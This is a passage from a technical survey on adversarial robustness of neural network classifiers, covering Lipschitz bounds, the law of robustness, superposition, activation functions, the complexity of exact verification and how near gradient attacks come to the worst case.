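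The theorems about gradient steps concern one fixed input, whereas Geuchen and colleagues bound the steepest slope over the whole input space. For one hidden layer, they prove that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed multiples of √d, with almost no restriction on width. Their weights are larger than is common, and with the usual scaling both bounds shrink by a factor of √d, so the steepest slope anywhere is only a constant factor above the typical slope at one point. Therefore, for a typical input, no perturbation much shorter than the gradient step could flip the output's sign.

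For deeper networks with d inputs and L hidden layers, the lower bound is still a multiple of √d if the width n is at least of order dL². The upper bound grows exponentially with depth but very slowly with width, through the factor √ln(en/(d + 1)). Increasing the width from 10 to 100 times the number of inputs raises that factor from about 1.8 to 2.4. The bounds do not determine whether the true constant also rises with width.

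Training does not always remove this weakness. In very wide networks, small adjustments to many units can be enough to fit the data, so each unit's weights stay close to their random starting values. This is called lazy training. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that a single gradient step on the input, again shorter than the input by a factor of order √d, still flips the prediction of such a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The result holds for every network whose weights stay close enough to their starting values, even if training included adversarial examples.

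The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a multiple of exp(d^0.24). If that multiple is 1, a width can satisfy both limits only when the network has more than about three million inputs. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell sharply around the predicted perturbation size. That accuracy improved when they let the weights move further from their starting values. This suggests that a wide network's robustness depends partly on how far training moves each unit's weights, which the initial scale of the weights and the learning rate affect.

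### The law of robustness

A network may need far more units to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, made this precise as a conjecture. Take N random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and label each one 1 or −1 at random. They conjectured that any network with one hidden layer of n units that fits these labels has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least

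c√(N/n),

where c is a fixed constant.

About N/d hidden units are enough to fit the labels of N points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is of order 100 units, and the conjecture then requires a slope of order 10. The slope could fall to order 5 with 400 units and to order 1 with 10,000 units. In the narrowest network that fits the labels, the slope is of order √d. Since the labels differ by 2, a perturbation of length about 1/√d could be enough to change the output's sign. The inputs have length 1, so this perturbation is the same size relative to the input as in a random network.

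One unit per data point is enough for a smooth fit. The function

f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

gives each data point xᵢ its own unit. At xᵢ itself, the unit receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it contributes exactly the label yᵢ. In high dimensions the other data points are almost at right angles to xᵢ, so they leave this unit off. At most one unit is on at any point of the sphere, and the slope there never exceeds 10, however many data points there are. According to the conjecture, a much narrower network could not do the same.

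Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved special cases, including the case where N is about equal to d. They also trained networks on random data, some with N units and others with 10N/d. As d grew, the steepest gradient they found stayed roughly constant in the wide networks and rose in proportion to √d in the narrow ones. They searched for this gradient by sampling random points. When Jordan and Dimakis compared that method with exact computation, it gave values well below the true Lipschitz constant.

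Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version. For a model with p parameters, they show that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(Nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A network with one hidden layer has about nd parameters, so this becomes √(N/n) again. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
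2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value at most inputs. Uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
3. The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.

The proof begins with one fixed function of slope L. By isoperimetry, its values at random inputs typically differ from their average by about L/√d, which is about 0.07 for L = 2 and d = 784. To fit random labels of 1 and −1, the function must be near 1 at about half the N points and near −1 at the others. For a single point, the chance of matching the less likely label is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all N points is at most about exp(−Nd/L²).

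For a family of M functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most M·exp(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a family with log M ≈ p, as long as the parameters are not too large. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about Nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(Nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke show that networks with two hidden layers can violate the law of robustness if their parameters are not bounded. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proves the conjectured law for networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Shmalo's preprint *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) claims a proof, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer and weights of any size, provided the activation is ReLU or another piecewise linear function.

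Large weights that do not cancel out make the function steep. Shmalo's argument for this uses the jump in slope where a unit switches. Two units that switch along different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other's jumps everywhere, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than 2L. In the example network, the gradient changes by (−3, 3) across unit 2's switching line, a jump of about 4.24, so the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant must be at least 2.12.

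The resulting bound depends on the number of distinct switching hyperplanes instead of the number of units. This agrees with the splitting argument, because the three copies of unit 2 share one hyperplane, which is counted once.

### What the law predicts for real data

Bubeck and Sellke tentatively compare their law with robust training on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The law predicts that a robust model needs about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments they cite, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

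For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. Bubeck and Sellke call the discussion highly speculative. The effective dimension and noise level are guesses, and the theorem is about ℓ2 slopes and fit to the training data, while the experiments used ℓ∞ perturbations and measured accuracy on new images.

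The prediction also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that on general data, about N parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, instead of Nd. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises a lower bound from this line of work that holds for any bounded data distribution and grows like N^(1/d). For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, N^(1/d) is 1.01, so the bound gives almost no reason for a network to be large. *Does Order Matter* also reports that the law extends from squared error to common classification losses.

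Even when all its assumptions hold, the law gives only a lower limit on the slope. Geuchen and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that large networks are robust, since they can still be steep. The law also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, which could avoid the need for so many parameters.

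### Why wider trained networks can be less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that widening a network can make its predictions easier to change. They trained 34-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which adds a penalty, weighted by a parameter λ, to the ordinary loss when predictions change within the ball.

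To avoid adversarial error, a network's prediction must be correct and must stay the same throughout the ball. Wu and colleagues treat these two requirements separately, and call the share of inputs with a constant prediction, right or wrong, the perturbation stability.

With λ fixed, the wider networks classified more unperturbed images correctly, but their stability fell steadily with width. These effects partly cancel, because a network is robust on an image only if it is both correct and stable on it. For example, a narrow network might be correct on 80 of 100 images and stable on 70, but robust on only 55. A wider network that is correct on 90 and stable on 62 could still be robust on 57. In the experiments, a network with five times the base width was slightly more robust overall than one with ten times.

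Wu and colleagues measured stability with attacks, so the true values may be lower. If the attacks worked better on wide networks, that would exaggerate the trend. But Wu and colleagues also offer an explanation from the theory of very wide networks, in which the local Lipschitz constant increases with width when λ stays the same. They recommend increasing λ for wider networks and propose a way to do so automatically, without repeating the search for the best value at every width.

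These results are compatible with the law of robustness. The law limits how smooth the best possible fit can be, and this limit loosens as width grows. Wu and colleagues instead measured the fits that one training method found. A wide network could reproduce a narrow network's function exactly by splitting units, so its lower stability was not inevitable. Training the wide network with the same λ produced a more accurate but less stable function.

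The comparisons also differ in that the law holds the fit to noisy labels constant, while Wu's wider networks fitted the data better. Their higher accuracy may therefore account for part of their loss of stability. A wide network with a larger λ can give up some of that accuracy for stability, and may do better overall than a narrow one.

### What an exact comparison would require

Exact methods could remove the uncertainty about attacks, but the exact results from Tjeng and colleagues do not isolate the effect of width, because their digit classifiers also differed in architecture and training method. Kaulen's results for wider and narrower CIFAR-10 networks do not isolate it either, because their error ranges are given for different radii.

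A fair comparison would use the same data, test inputs, norm and radius at every width, and train several networks per width from different random initialisations. It would tune regularisation strength separately for each width, since Wu's results show that one setting can favour narrow networks. It would also control the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate, because otherwise the wide networks may train lazily while the narrow ones do not. Reporting accuracy and stability separately would show whether a wider network is less robust or has learned to distinguish more inputs.

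The minimum distortion ρ is a better measure for classifiers than the worst-case output change Δ(ε). Multiplying all output weights by 10 makes Δ(ε) ten times larger but changes no prediction, so a difference in Δ(ε) between two widths may reflect only the scale of the scores.

Unfinished runs could also bias the comparison. If the solver times out more often on wide networks and the researchers drop those inputs, the remaining inputs are probably easier. Keeping the upper and lower bounds for every input avoids this bias. To check the solver, one could split the units of a trained narrow network until it is as wide as the others. Its minimum distortions should stay exactly the same, and any increase in solving time would come from width alone.

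### More features than hidden dimensions

A narrow layer can also make a network sensitive by forcing features to share dimensions. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature of its input, such as the presence of a wheel, as a direction in a hidden layer. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when few features are present at once, but each active feature slightly affects the readings of others.

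Suppose a layer with n dimensions stores m features as vectors v₁, …, vₘ of length 1. An input x, with one coordinate per feature, produces the hidden vector Σ xᵢvᵢ. The network reads feature j back as

ReLU(Σ (vⱼ·vᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ).

While this output is active, its gradient has coordinates vⱼ·vᵢ. The largest change under an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is therefore ε times the square root of Σ (vⱼ·vᵢ)².

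This sum has a simple value if the vectors are spread evenly, in what mathematicians call a tight frame. Along any n directions at right angles, the squared components of all the vectors add up to m, because each vector has length 1. In a tight frame, every direction gets an equal share, m/n. The sum for feature j is then m/n too, and the output can change by up to

√(m/n)·ε.

When five features share two hidden dimensions, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can raise a feature's output by up to √2.5 ε ≈ 1.58ε. For ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation for feature 1 is about (0.063, 0.020, −0.051, −0.051, 0.020). It raises the output by 0.158, of which only 0.063 comes from the feature's own input. If each feature had its own dimension, the maximum rise would be 0.1. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the dual-norm formula gives a maximum rise of 3.24ε for the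 pentagon and ε for separate dimensions.

Widening the layer reduces this effect if the number of features stays the same. With 100 features, the factor is 2.24 for 20 dimensions, 1.58 for 40 and 1 for 100. But a wider layer also has room for more features, and if their number grows in proportion to the width, the factor does not change.

### Experiments on toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks of this kind to reproduce 100 features from 20 hidden units. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because networks store more features when each one is rare. Perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 10% of the average input length. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite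 directions.

The tight-frame formula does not explain this drop. Opposite pairs have two features per dimension, so the formula gives them a factor of √2, the same as any other tight frame with that ratio. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the pattern of interference matters as well as its total amount. They also found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), another single-author preprint, studies which features adversarial training removes from the same type of network. In one experiment, 30 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed the 70 weak features and no others at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of these levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features.

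The result is unsurprising given the experiment's design. The allowed perturbation was 10% of the average input length, which is roughly 1 or more. That is at least about five times the largest value a weak feature could have, so an attacker could easily erase a weak feature or make it appear. The experiment shows that training drops features that cannot be protected, but it does not test what happens to features that are only somewhat vulnerable.

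Both studies based their main results on an attack that adds a little noise, to avoid points where ReLU units block the gradient, and then takes a single gradient step. This attack is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Gorton and Lewis also repeated an earlier experiment with an attack that is optimal for one output at a time. They did not use it for their main results because the perturbation that changes one output most may not cause the largest total error across all 100 outputs.

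In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) compared PGD attacks with a known optimum on trained linear classifiers with fewer hidden dimensions than classes. For a given pair of classes, the score difference is linear in the input, so the formula for the linear case gives the worst ℓ2 perturbation. PGD found almost the same direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30.

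| Study | Network | Main attack | Comparison with an optimal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | 100 features in 20 hidden units | one gradient step | separate experiment, one output at a time |
| Elimadi | 100 features in 20 hidden units | one gradient step | none |
| Stevinson and colleagues | linear classifiers with 6 to 90 classes | PGD | exact formula for each pair of classes |
| Stevinson and colleagues | vision transformers with a narrow final layer | PGD | none |

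In the vision transformers, the layer before the class scores had between 0.2 and 1 dimensions per class. Successful attacks followed the interference pattern the theory predicts, but without exact values we can't tell how much worse the true worst case was. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

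## How the activation function affects the worst case

The choice of activation function may affect both whether the worst case can be computed exactly and how robust the trained network is. Most exact methods assume ReLU because it is piecewise linear, which makes the search easier, but this is no reason to expect ReLU networks to be more robust.

### Activations with straight pieces

Splitting a ReLU network into cases works because each unit becomes linear once its state is fixed. The same is true of any piecewise linear activation. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives the general construction. Each unit is assigned an interval from p to q on which the activation is a straight line, σ(z) = az + b, and the constraints p ≤ z ≤ q and y = az + b are added. With an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball, each choice of intervals gives a linear program.

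Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of a slope of zero, has two intervals per unit, like ReLU. Hard tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, has three. A ReLU verifier can handle it without modification, because it equals

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

Wurm uses this construction to show that a violation always has a short proof, consisting of the list of intervals and the violated condition. The argument does not cover the ℓ2 norm, although the split into cases still works there. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) also shows that the search for a violating input is in NP for every piecewise linear activation.

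### An exact answer for quadratic units

Some curved activations also allow an exact answer. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, study networks with one hidden layer and the activation

σ(z) = 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47,

whose coefficients make it a rough approximation of ReLU. The output is a quadratic function of the input, however many hidden units there are. If unit j has input weights wⱼ and output weight cⱼ, a perturbation changes the output by exactly

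f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) = g·δ + δᵀQδ,

where g is the gradient at x₀ and Q = 0.09 Σ cⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ.

Maximising this expression over an ℓ2 ball is known as a trust-region problem. If Q has a positive eigenvalue, the function curves upwards in some direction, so a gradient search could stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. One can still find and prove the global maximum by adding and subtracting λ‖δ‖²:

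g·δ + δᵀQδ = λ‖δ‖² + [g·δ − δᵀ(λI − Q)δ].

Choose a λ ≥ 0 that is at least as large as every eigenvalue of Q. The bracket is then a concave function of δ, so it is largest where its gradient is zero, which means

2(λI − Q)δ = g.

The term λ‖δ‖² is largest on the surface of the ball. If the solution δ also has length ε, it maximises both terms, so no other allowed perturbation can do better. When the maximum lies inside the ball, the same condition holds with λ = 0.

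Finding λ takes a one-dimensional search, because the solution δ gets shorter as λ grows. In a special case, λ equals the largest eigenvalue and the equations don't determine δ along one direction, so one extends δ along that direction until its length is ε. The computation takes polynomial time. If the search stops early, any λ above the largest eigenvalue still gives a certified bound on the rise, λε² + ½g·δ, where δ solves the equation for that λ.

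Replacing ReLU with this activation in the example network gives g = (−0.64, 0.694) at the origin, and Q has 0.36 and 0.18 on its diagonal and −0.27 in the other two entries. For ε = 1, the search finds λ ≈ 1.019, and the equations become

2(0.659δ₁ + 0.27δ₂) = −0.64,

2(0.27δ₁ + 0.839δ₂) = 0.694.

The solution is about (−0.754, 0.656), which has length 1. The largest eigenvalue of Q is about 0.555, less than λ, so this is the worst perturbation. It raises the output by 1.49. For the ReLU version, the worst perturbation in the same ball is (−0.83, 0.55), which raises the output by 1.61.

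Kuelbs and colleagues also derive a semidefinite program that computes the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. The trust-region method does not apply if pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, because the allowed set is then no longer a simple ball. It also cannot handle a second layer of quadratic units, which makes the output a polynomial of degree four.

### Why the ℓ∞ version is hard

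Over an ℓ∞ ball, the worst case is NP-hard to compute even for one layer of quadratic units, because the maximum-cut problem reduces to it. The maximum-cut problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups.

Consider a network built from a graph, with one input per vertex and, for each edge between vertices i and j, one unit that computes (xᵢ − xⱼ)². The output is the sum of these units. This sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin at a corner, where every input is −1 or 1. There, an edge contributes 4 if its two vertices have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. Since the output at the origin is 0, the worst-case output change is four times the size of the graph's maximum cut.

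Any division of a triangle's vertices into two groups cuts at most two of its three edges, so Δ(1) = 8. Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the worst case for the same network is the largest eigenvalue of Q, which is 3. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius √3. The largest output in that ℓ2 ball is 9, which gives an upper bound slightly above the true value of 8. The exact value is hard to find for a large graph.

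### Linear bounds on curved activations

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. GELU resembles ReLU with a smooth bend. It multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Verifiers enclose these functions between two straight lines, as CROWN does for ReLU.

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for bounding sigmoid and tanh with straight lines. Both functions bend downwards for positive inputs. If a unit's range is entirely positive, any tangent lies above the curve, and the line joining the two endpoints lies below it. If the range is entirely negative, tangents lie below the curve and the line joining the endpoints lies above it. If the range contains zero, an upper line that touches the curve on the positive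 side must also stay above it at the left endpoint.

For the sigmoid, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive the tangent directly from its slope α, which lies between 0 and 1/4. The upper tangent touches the curve at

z* = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1),

and its equation is y = αz + σ(z*) − αz*. With α = 0.2, the point of contact is about 0.96 and the line is 0.2z + 0.531. This line is a valid upper bound as long as the unit's input never falls below about −2.1. By symmetry, 0.2z + 0.469 is a valid lower bound for inputs up to about 2.1. For a unit whose input ranges from −2 to 2, the lines are only 0.062 apart.

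Because the formula is differentiable, a verifier can improve the slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. König and colleagues instead search automatically for two settings that determine the tangent points throughout a network. This improved the certified lower bound on the output by 25% on average.

Tighter lines are often not enough, so verifiers also use branch and bound. Unlike a ReLU, a curved activation has no obvious place to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. GenBaB computes these points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table that can be reused for every input. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 112 seconds for one with sine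 activations.

Splitting the input range of a curved activation reduces the error, but no finite number of splits removes it. Each halving shrinks the largest gap between the curve and the line joining its endpoints to about a quarter of its previous size, so eight halvings reduce a gap of 0.06 to below one millionth.

### What GenBaB could verify

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on eight MNIST classifiers with sigmoid or tanh units, using the first 100 test images for each. The PGD limit in the table is the largest number of images that could be robust, given the adversarial examples PGD found. A network labelled 6×100 has six layers of 100 units.

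| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Verified without branching | Verified by GenBaB | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid convolutional | 0.014 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh convolutional | 0.005 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

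For the sigmoid 6×100 network, the adversarial error on these images is between 7% and 29%. Branching did not improve the results for two of the networks. Shi and colleagues think their initial bounds were too loose, possibly because the networks had not been trained for robustness. Earlier work with the verifier Marabou wrongly reported 96 robust images for the sigmoid 9×100 network, where the PGD limit shows that at most 92 could be robust.

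Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with each of four activation functions in the same way, using PGD perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. For each network, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify or PGD could attack, and kept 100 of the rest. The table shows the results for the 4×100 networks with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Activation | Without branching | Basic branching | GenBaB |
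|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Basic branching always splits a range in the middle and chooses which unit to split with a simpler rule adapted from ReLU networks. For sine, a better selection rule raised the number of verified images from 9 to 56, and better splitting points then raised it to 60. Larger networks were harder to verify. With 500 units per layer, GenBaB verified 24 images for sigmoid, 22 for sine and 39 for GELU.

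### Limits on exact verification

Quadratic units can multiply two numbers, since

xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²).

A network with nonlinear polynomial activations can represent a system of polynomial equations. Bournez and colleagues, in their work on repeatedly applied networks, cite a proof by Wurm that exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete for these activations. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The efficient method for quadratic units is consistent with this result because it handles only networks with one hidden layer and one output, with perturbations confined to an ℓ2 ball.

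Polynomial equations are harder than linear ones partly because their solutions can be irrational. The solutions of x² = 2, for instance, have infinitely many digits. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) describes the class ∃ℝ as the problems whose solutions an idealised computer could check quickly if it could store and combine real numbers exactly. This computer has no operation for exponentials, so it is unclear whether the class covers networks with sigmoid units.

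For sigmoid and tanh networks, no one knows whether any algorithm can always give an exact answer. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this problem to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s and that is still open. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Such an algorithm could also verify sigmoid networks, because y = sigmoid(z) is equivalent to y(eᶻ + 1) = eᶻ. Isac and colleagues also prove the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic activation ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

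In practice, the difficulty arises when the maximum output exactly equals the threshold. A verifier can show that a maximum of 0.7 is below a threshold of 0.70001 by refining its bounds far enough, but if the threshold is exactly 0.7, the bounds may keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it.

Allowing a small tolerance τ avoids this. In the version Bournez and colleagues study, the verifier must return "yes" if some output comes within τ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2τ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with tanh, sigmoid, GELU and many other activations. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier NP-completeness result for computing a network's extreme outputs within a tolerance.

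The proof for width 6 starts from the hard ReLU networks of width 4 and approximates them with smooth units. Four units per layer copy values using a nearly straight part of the activation. For example, tanh(0.01x)/0.01 differs from x by less than 0.004% when x is between −1 and 1. Two more units approximate a ReLU. Verifying a network with smooth activations to within a tolerance is therefore about as hard, in the worst case, as verifying a ReLU network exactly.

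### Steep activations and robust networks

The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 1/4, while that of tanh is 1. It might seem that sigmoid networks must be less sensitive to perturbations. But the two functions are related by

tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1,

so one can replace a tanh unit with a sigmoid unit:

c·tanh(w·x + b) = 2c·sigmoid(2w·x + 2b) − c.

A sigmoid unit can replace a tanh unit with output weight c by doubling the input weights, bias and output weight, and adding −c to the next layer's bias. The larger weights compensate for the sigmoid's gentler slope. Replacing every unit this way turns any tanh network into a sigmoid network of the same width that computes the same function, so the worst-case output change and the minimum distortion are also the same.

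Any difference in robustness between trained sigmoid and tanh networks must therefore come from training. For instance, a penalty on squared weights is four times as large for the sigmoid network's doubled input weights, which pushes that network towards flatter functions. The starting weights and the learning rate also affect the two networks differently.

### Random networks with other activations

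Random networks have small adversarial perturbations with almost any activation. Montanari and Wu (2022) prove this without an upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. For one hidden layer, the activation must be continuous and not constant, and its slope must exist almost everywhere, vary continuously there and grow no faster than a polynomial. If the input has length √d, where d is the input dimension, a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as the width and d grow. The step's length can grow arbitrarily slowly, so it becomes negligible compared with √d.

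Earlier proofs showed that the network is almost linear throughout a small ball. Montanari and Wu only need it to be almost linear along the gradient. The gradient depends on the random weights, which complicates the analysis, but the state of the hidden layer at x depends only on the weights' components along x. The components perpendicular to x are still random and independent, so one can calculate how the output changes over a step along the gradient.

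The activation function σ affects how far an input must move to change the sign of the network's output. In a wide random network, each hidden unit receives a standard normal input z. The typical output size is the root mean square of σ(z), and the typical gradient length is the root mean square of σ′(z). Dividing the output size by the gradient length estimates this distance.

| Activation | Typical output | Typical gradient length | Ratio |
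|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Tanh | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| z² | 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Sigmoid | 0.54 | 0.21 | 2.56 |
| Sigmoid minus 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The sigmoid seems more robust because its average value is 0.5 instead of 0, which adds a random constant to the network's output. Subtracting 0.5 from every unit's output removes this constant without changing the gradient, and the ratio then falls to about the level of the other activations.

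The scale of the input also matters, as in Montanari and Wu's example of the activation ReLU(z − 1). If the input is much shorter than √d, almost every unit receives a number far below 1 and stays off, so a small perturbation changes nothing. This does not happen with activations like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

### How saturation hides adversarial examples

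A sigmoid or tanh unit is saturated when its input is so large, positive or negative, that its output hardly changes. The gradient is then close to zero, and an attack that follows it may fail even though a harmful perturbation exists nearby.

For f(x) = −sigmoid(200x + 20) at x₀ = 0, the sigmoid's input is 20, and its output is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The usual formula for the sigmoid's slope, σ(1 − σ), then gives exactly 0, so a gradient attack starting there does not move. But at x = −0.2 the input is −20 and the sigmoid's output is almost 0, so f rises by about 1. Linear bounds account for this possibility because they use the sigmoid's whole input range, which is −20 to 60 for ε = 0.2.

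Training can increase saturation by making the weights larger. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives an input of 2 at x₀, where its slope is about 0.1. Multiplying its input weights and bias by 10 does not move the point where its output crosses 0.5. The slope at x₀ with respect to the original input falls to about 0.00000002, but the steepest slope rises from 0.25 to 2.5. An attack that uses the gradient at x₀ therefore has a smaller gradient to follow, even though the network's local Lipschitz constant may have increased.

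ReLU also hides gradients, because a unit that is off has zero slope. Unit 2 of the example network is off at the origin. With GELU, it has a slope of 0.13 there, and the network's gradient changes from (1, −1) to about (0.47, −0.26). The signs stay the same, so an FGSM step with ε = 1 still goes in the wrong direction, to (1, −1), where the output is 1.8 higher than at the origin. At (−1, 1) it is 3.2 higher.

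### Comparisons of trained networks

Smooth activations may still help during adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and adjusts its weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth activations in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and ordinary accuracy improved slightly. They attribute the gain to better gradients, which help training find stronger attacks and make better weight updates. Both attack figures were measured against PGD, so they are only upper limits on the true robust accuracy. If smooth gradients also make the test attack stronger, the comparison may understate the benefit.

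Kuelbs and colleagues compared training methods more than activations. For quadratic units, they built the exact ℓ2 worst case into the training problem and rewrote that problem as a semidefinite program, whose solution gives the best weights if the network is wide enough. On a breast cancer dataset, the resulting network was 76% accurate under an FGSM attack of size 0.9, compared with 15% for a network trained without perturbations. FGSM is a weak attack and uses the ℓ∞ norm, so this test did not measure the exact ℓ2 worst case used in training.

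They also trained ReLU networks with constraints that stop any unit from changing state within the ball around a training input, which makes the linear formula exact there. In a larger test, they retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18 with each activation. Both versions were considerably more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights for which small changes barely affect the loss. Since the improvement was large with both activations, most of it probably came from the training method.

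GenBaB's results are certified, but they cannot be used to rank the activations either. The MNIST networks used different radii for sigmoid and tanh. On CIFAR-10 the radius and training method were the same, but Shi and colleagues selected the test images separately for each network, so images that an activation made easy to certify would be left out of its test set. GenBaB verified 82 images for GELU and 49 for tanh, but these counts measure how well it handled the remaining images, so the GELU network was not necessarily more robust.

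## How close gradient attacks come to the exact optimum

Many of the comparisons between widths and activation functions measure robustness with PGD. If PGD misses the worst-case perturbation more often on one network than on another, the first network can look more robust when it isn't. On small networks, researchers have checked how far attacks fall short by computing the exact optimum for the same inputs.

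### Where the attack stops in the example network

The example network's gradient at the origin is (1, −1), so an FGSM step over an ℓ∞ ball goes to (ε, −ε). The output at that corner is ε + 0.5 once ε is at least 0.2. The output at the opposite corner, (−ε, ε), is 5ε − 1.7 once ε is at least 0.5. The two outputs are equal at ε = 0.55. FGSM finds the true maximum up to that radius, and its shortfall grows steadily beyond it. At ε = 1, the attack reaches 1.5 at (1, −1), while checking every linear piece shows that the true maximum is 3.3.

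More steps do not help, because at (1, −1) only unit 1 is on and the gradient is (1, 0), which points out of the square. PGD therefore returns to the same point after every step. With small steps from the origin, PGD takes a slightly different route because unit 3 switches off at x₂ = −0.2, but it ends on the same edge with the same output. On the straight line from the origin to (−1, 1), the output stays below its starting value for the first three eighths of the distance, so an attack that only ever increases the output cannot cross that stretch.

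PGD therefore often starts from a random point in the ball. For the square at ε = 1, the result with small steps depends on which units are on at the starting point.

| Units at the starting point | Share of the square | Where PGD ends | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 on | 28% | (−1, 1) | 3.3 |
| Unit 2 off, unit 1 on | 62.5% | right edge | 1.5 |
| Units 1 and 2 off | 9% | flat piece | 0 |

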